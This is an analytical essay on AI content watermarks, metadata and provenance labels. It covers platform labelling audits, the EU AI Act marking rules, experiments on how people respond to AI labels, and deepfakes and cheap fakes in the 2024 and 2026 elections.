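Most people never run a detector, so they learn about a mark only if an app or platform shows it to them. Google had trouble with this from the start. At I/O in May 2023, it made promises about watermarks and metadata and introduced Magic Editor, which alters photographs with generative AI. That autumn, according to Android Authority's *Google won't say how (or if) it will enforce watermarks* (2023), reporters looked for the mark on photographs edited with Google's AI tools and couldn't find it.

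When they asked Google for instructions, a spokesperson told them the information was in the metadata and they could read it with an online tool from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), a standards body for the news industry. They uploaded a photograph edited with Magic Editor, and the tool displayed the tag "AI-Generated with Google". The unedited original had no such tag.

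So Google had recorded the edit, but in metadata rather than a watermark, and few of its users would have found it. The reporters asked whether Google Photos or a right-click in Chrome would eventually show the information, and got no reply. Google began adding checks to Chrome in May 2026, almost two and a half years after the article appeared.

Social networks were also slow to act on the marks. For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed it had Content Credentials and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was synthetic, in a description that viewers had to click to see. A Google spokesperson said adoption of the standard would take time.

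Indicator carried out a larger audit the same month and another in March 2026, and Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their own that September:

| Audit | Test | AI content labelled |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One video on eight platforms | One platform of eight |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% overall; 55% on Pinterest, the best |
| Indicator, March 2026 | Over 200 images and videos on five platforms | 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest, about 50% on YouTube, about a third on TikTok, 14% on Instagram |
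| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% overall; 82% on Instagram, 63% on YouTube, 59% on TikTok, 41% on X |

The platforms appear to be improving, but the audits used different files and platforms, so the figures for Instagram, which rose from 14% to 82%, are not directly comparable. Many of the failures in March occurred because platforms did not pick up information that was in the file, a problem that better coordination could fix. According to IPTC (2026), Instagram seemed to read the metadata field that Meta's generator used but ignore Content Credentials, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both but could not interpret the version of Content Credentials that Google used.

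By September, all four platforms labelled every Gemini file that Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded, but TikTok and YouTube still missed OpenAI's. The team then downloaded the posts it could. Most of the original metadata was gone, but Google's and OpenAI's tools could still detect their signals. This is further evidence that SynthID survives ordinary handling. Platforms could use these signals to recognise a file that has already passed through another network.

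The same study also examined other people's posts. The team searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" and annotated 400 of the resulting posts. They identified 43 as deepfakes under the EU's definition, which covers realistic fake scenes and objects as well as people. The coders counted only clear cases, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Only 14 of the 43, or 33%, carried a platform's label. That is well below the 61% for the team's own uploads, perhaps because some creators used tools that add no mark or posted files that had already lost theirs.

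### The EU's marking duty

Until 2026, marking was largely voluntary in Europe. Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act now requires companies that provide generative AI to mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable format. Their methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible" (quoted in Verfassungsblog, 2026). The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

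A voluntary code of practice, adopted on 10 June, explains how companies can comply. Google signed it on 24 July. In the announcement, Massin, who heads Google's government affairs work with the EU institutions, supported transparency but worried that too many overlapping labels and legal notices would make it harder for people to get clear context. By August, the relevant section of the code had 82 signatories. Indicator reported that they had agreed to build a detector. A new California law also requires large providers to offer a detector.

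These rules should lead more commercial generators to mark their output, including those that have never joined Google's scheme. They will have less effect on people who run unmarked open-weight models at home. The AI Act also requires visible disclosure of deepfakes, but Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that it exempts individuals acting in a purely personal capacity, an exemption that may cover many of the people who post deepfakes on social media. A separate law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the measures that large platforms can take against serious risks, but does not require them.

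A mark also fails to meet the purpose of the law if nobody outside the company can detect it. Companies that build Gemini into their own products through Google's developer interface, the Gemini API, need to know whether the text it returns is marked. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a staff member first said that the text did not carry SynthID, then corrected the answer to say that it did. When developers asked how they or a regulator could confirm this, Google replied that no public tool can yet check text from the API. It said that text support for a detection service was in development, but gave no release date.

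## Does provenance information protect people and elections from deception?

A watermark protects a voter only if several steps succeed. The generator has to add the mark, and the mark has to survive until the picture reaches the voter. A platform then has to show it, or the voter has to look it up. Finally, the voter has to understand the mark and change what they believe or share because of it. The process often fails at an early step. Only a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on social media in September 2026 carried a platform's label. Experiments on labels test the later steps, because participants are shown the label.

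### What people do with an AI label

People mostly understand the wording of AI labels. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker et al., 2025) cites earlier research in which participants correctly took "AI Generated" to describe how the content was made, and took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that someone intended to mislead them. The neutral label, "AI Generated", is more accurate, but it leaves viewers to decide whether a post is true.

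To see how people make that decision, Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked 1,354 people, half in the United States and half in the EU, to judge news posts with pictures. The posts made true or false claims, and both kinds came with either AI-generated or human-made pictures. One group saw no labels. Another saw "AI-Generated" on all the AI pictures. A third saw labels with mistakes, where some AI pictures had no label and some human-made pictures were labeled as AI-generated.

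Labels helped with the posts they are meant for, which are false claims with AI pictures. Participants correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But people who saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The study's statistical model implies that belief in those true claims fell by roughly five percentage points and belief in those false claims rose by roughly three, and neither side effect was clearly smaller than the benefit.

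Participants seem to have used the label as a shortcut, treating labelled posts as false and unlabelled ones as true. The researchers also measured how well people told true claims from false ones overall, using a standard score from psychology:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Somebody who cannot tell true claims from false ones scores 0. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. A person who believes half of all true claims would believe 32% of false claims at the first score and 34% at the second. Labels were supposed to raise the score, but it fell by a tiny amount that is only just statistically significant.

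The result depends partly on the mix of posts. The shortcut would work better in a feed where AI pictures nearly always accompany falsehoods, and worse where publishers routinely use them as illustrations. The participants also knew their task was to judge the truth, so they probably paid more attention than people scrolling through a feed. If only a third of deepfakes carry a label, a gain of 2.8 points on each labelled fake averages less than one point across all of them.

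Studies of fact-checkers' warnings had already found that unlabelled posts gain credibility, which researchers call the implied truth effect. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. A short notice telling users that some AI content has no label may therefore not prevent the effect.

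Labels on text also make readers more doubtful. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested this on a probability sample of British adults, half of whom saw a label calling the text AI-generated. The label lowered perceived accuracy but had limited other effects. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student-athletes. Some were told that an expert AI model wrote it, some that a human expert did, and some were told nothing about the author. The message was about equally persuasive in all three groups.

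That finding suggests that labels offer little protection against AI-written propaganda that argues a case without inventing evidence. It doesn't carry over directly to deepfakes, because a fake recording of a candidate matters only if people think the candidate really said the words, whereas an argument about student-athletes can be sound whoever wrote it. The evidence on sharing is more limited. Höltervennhoff and colleagues summarise an experiment with ten label designs, in which every label convinced people that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much they engaged with it.

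Detailed provenance records can also mislead people. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) measured participants' trust in media before and after they saw such records. When the record was incomplete or invalid, trust fell, even for an authentic news image. Participants confused the quality of the record with the truth of the picture, so a complete, valid record could also lead people to trust a deceptive image. Many platforms still damage or remove Content Credentials, so honest photographers could lose credibility.

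### The Munich accord

Technology companies made provenance part of a public promise about elections in 2024. On 16 February, Google and 19 other companies signed the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024), according to PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024). The accord later had 27 signatories. It covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that deceptively imitate candidates or election officials, or that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote.

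The signatories promised to support tools such as C2PA's metadata and SynthID, which were both named in the accord. They also promised to work "toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to realistic content from their models. A company could release thousands of unmarked images without clearly breaking that promise, which was much looser than Pichai's 2023 metadata pledge. The accord did not cover research demonstrations or models meant mainly for business customers. The signatories conceded that no combination of watermarks, metadata and classifiers could remove the risk entirely.

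A year later, *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute in New York, examined what the companies had reported about their progress. It drew on their replies to a letter from Senator Mark Warner, their updates on the accord's website and their answers to the center's own questions. About 85% of the companies had replied to Warner, but fewer than half had used either of the other two channels. On average, companies reported on about two-thirds of the accord's eight commitments.

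Google did comparatively well. It was one of six companies that responded all three times, and the Brennan Center praised its reply to Warner as a strong example of reporting. However, the Brennan Center singled out media literacy, information panels about elections and €25 million for a fund that supports fact-checkers, none of which is a provenance tool. It also accepted the companies' accounts without checking them, so its ratings measure how fully the companies described their work and cannot show whether that work protected any voters from deception.

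### Deepfakes in the 2024 elections

The Brennan Center found no direct evidence that AI-generated disinformation had changed the result of a major election in 2024. Little of this can be credited to the accord, because deceptive deepfakes seem to have been less common than people feared. Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections, taken from WIRED magazine's worldwide list. The Knight First Amendment Institute published their analysis as *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

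The two researchers found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. A California candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to speak to voters. In Venezuela, journalists used AI presenters to avoid government retaliation. For each of the 39 deceptive cases, the researchers estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI, and it was never more than a few hundred dollars. They concluded that the supply of fakes was not the main problem, because misinformation mostly reaches partisans who already agree with it and don't need a sophisticated forgery to be convinced.

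WIRED's list may have missed many cases, as Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge, and people are less likely to report a deepfake that fools them. Their cost estimates are also more persuasive for a single fake than for hundreds. A campaign can easily afford a few hundred dollars, but that price would deter a bored teenager, who can now make a fake almost for free.

Watermarks can do little in some settings, as the best-known case of 2024 shows. Before the New Hampshire primary, voters received phone calls in which a clone of President Biden's voice asked them not to vote. The man who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. Even a perfect audio watermark would not have helped voters who answered, because nothing on the line would have checked for it, though it could have helped investigators later. The Federal Communications Commission fined the person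 responsible for the calls $6 million under robocall rules that predate voice cloning.

### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI had become an ordinary part of American campaigning. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 political ads made or enhanced with AI in May and 164 by early September. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that the group had found 220 by 11 October, with $137 million spent on them, compared with less than $50,000 in 2024. Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that final spending was $187 million. These totals include harmless uses, such as a generated handshake in place of stock footage.

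PolitiFact suggested that the growth came partly because President Trump's administration now used AI images routinely, which made them seem normal. Campaigns had previously feared a backlash from the press and the public.

More than 70% of the ads in the October count had no disclaimer, and no federal law required one. By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI in political advertising, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*, and the most common kind requires a disclaimer that viewers can see or hear. Colorado and Washington also require a label in the metadata. Only the disclaimer helps viewers when an ad runs on broadcast television.

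The Wesleyan researchers found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and visual inspection by their coders. They point out that this method undercounts the ads, and it probably favours those whose use of AI is obvious. But *Generative Propaganda* (2025) found that influencers and political consultants often make their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

In the Texas Senate race, an ad for the Republican Ken Paxton showed an AI-generated version of his opponent, James Talarico, writing in a Bible with a crayon and delivering an invented monologue on God and gender. Viewers who recognise such an ad as AI learn nothing from a label. They may still absorb its message, as Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg. A label could help viewers who don't recognise it, and there may be many of them. Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking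 Network, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that busy people often mistake parody for the real thing. The newspaper added its own disclosure when it reproduced a frame from another AI ad.

*AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) called Talarico one of the most deepfaked candidates of the election, which he won. His victory makes it hard to argue that the fakes were decisive, but he might have won by more without them. It is also not evidence for or against watermarks, because nobody knows how many voters saw a label or checked for a mark.

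Tests by the Brennan Center suggest that voters who did check could easily have received a wrong answer. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how the team used AI tools to make fake election scenes, such as a person stuffing ballots into a drop box, and then asked chatbots whether the results were authentic. Most chatbots got it wrong, even with pictures they had made themselves. By October, Gemini had also stopped adding the visible watermark the team had seen on its pictures in the spring. A visible mark is easy to crop out, but voters who would never think to run a detector can still see it.

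### Real footage, cheap edits and plain lies

A more basic objection to relying on AI watermarks is that most political deception doesn't involve AI. The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit, found that "cheap fakes", made with ordinary editing or by misusing real footage, appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in misinformation about the 2024 US election. By that count, a flawless watermark on every piece of AI content would have flagged only one item in eight. The ratio in Bangladesh was over twenty to one. Neither ratio accounts for how many people saw each item, so a few popular deepfakes could matter more than their number suggests.

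Kapoor and Narayanan give examples of what a watermark would miss. Someone slowed down a speech by Kamala Harris so that she seemed to slur her words. In India, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory. Other falsehoods need no footage. Bruce Schneier, a security expert at Harvard, told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the main false stories of the 2024 campaign, the claims that immigrants were eating pets and the rumours about hurricane relief.

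The reply is that AI watermarks are only one kind of provenance information. Image histories and signed originals can help with some of the other cases:

| Deception | AI watermark | Image history | Camera-signed original |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated scene | Helps if the generator added a readable mark | Helps once somebody has investigated the picture | Cannot expose the fake directly |
| Old footage presented as new | No help | Helps if an earlier copy is online | Helps if the record includes the date |
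| Genuine speech, slowed or cut | No help | May lead to the full version | Allows a comparison with the full version |
| False claim without any footage | No help | No help | No help |

A British case from May 2024 fits the second row. A video of the Labour MP Rachael Maskell calling for mass migration to "keep going" spread among right-wing users. It was genuine footage from a 2015 rally, according to Verdict, but it looked AI-generated because her mouth didn't seem to match her words and the BBC logo appeared to move. A detector that found no watermark would have been right, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who thought the speech was recent. An earlier copy with a date would have shown that the video was old and genuine.

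"About this image" is therefore better suited to common forms of political deception than SynthID is. But to use it, people have to become suspicious of an image, search for its history and read the results, whereas participants in a label experiment see the label without asking for it. People who already agree with a post have little reason to make that effort. The tool may protect voters mainly through the journalists and fact-checkers who use it.

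### The liar's dividend

Realistic fakes also give people an excuse to deny real recordings. Researchers call this the liar's dividend. A politician caught on tape can plausibly claim that AI made the recording, and raising doubt may be enough even if the claim doesn't convince everybody.

Ridout said that voters who can no longer tell what is true may be tempted to trust nothing at all. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports survey data in which one of election officials' main worries was that AI content would undermine trust in the voting process. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite two studies in which warnings about deepfakes added to the doubt by making people more suspicious of both real and fake videos.

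An AI detector provides only weak evidence against a politician who falsely claims that a real recording is fake. If the detector finds no watermark, the politician can reply that the forger used a tool that doesn't add one, which is a reasonable point given the current gaps in coverage. A signature from the camera is much stronger because it is positive evidence of the recording's origin.

Few genuine recordings have such a signature, and wider use would make the rest easier to dismiss. Suppose that 100 genuine clips and 100 fakes are in circulation and that no fake has a valid signature. If cameras sign 10 of the genuine clips, 90 of the 190 unsigned clips are real, or 47%. If cameras sign 90, only 10 of the 110 unsigned clips are real, or 9%. Signatures would then protect most genuine recordings very well, but the remaining ones could include a waiter's recording of a private fundraiser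 on an old phone, the sort of evidence a politician is most likely to deny.

For such a recording, the usual methods of journalism still matter more than the file. Reporters can find other people who were in the room, compare a second recording, or ask the politician for the full version. If a recording does have a signature, reporters and courts can check it, but the politician's supporters may not want to.
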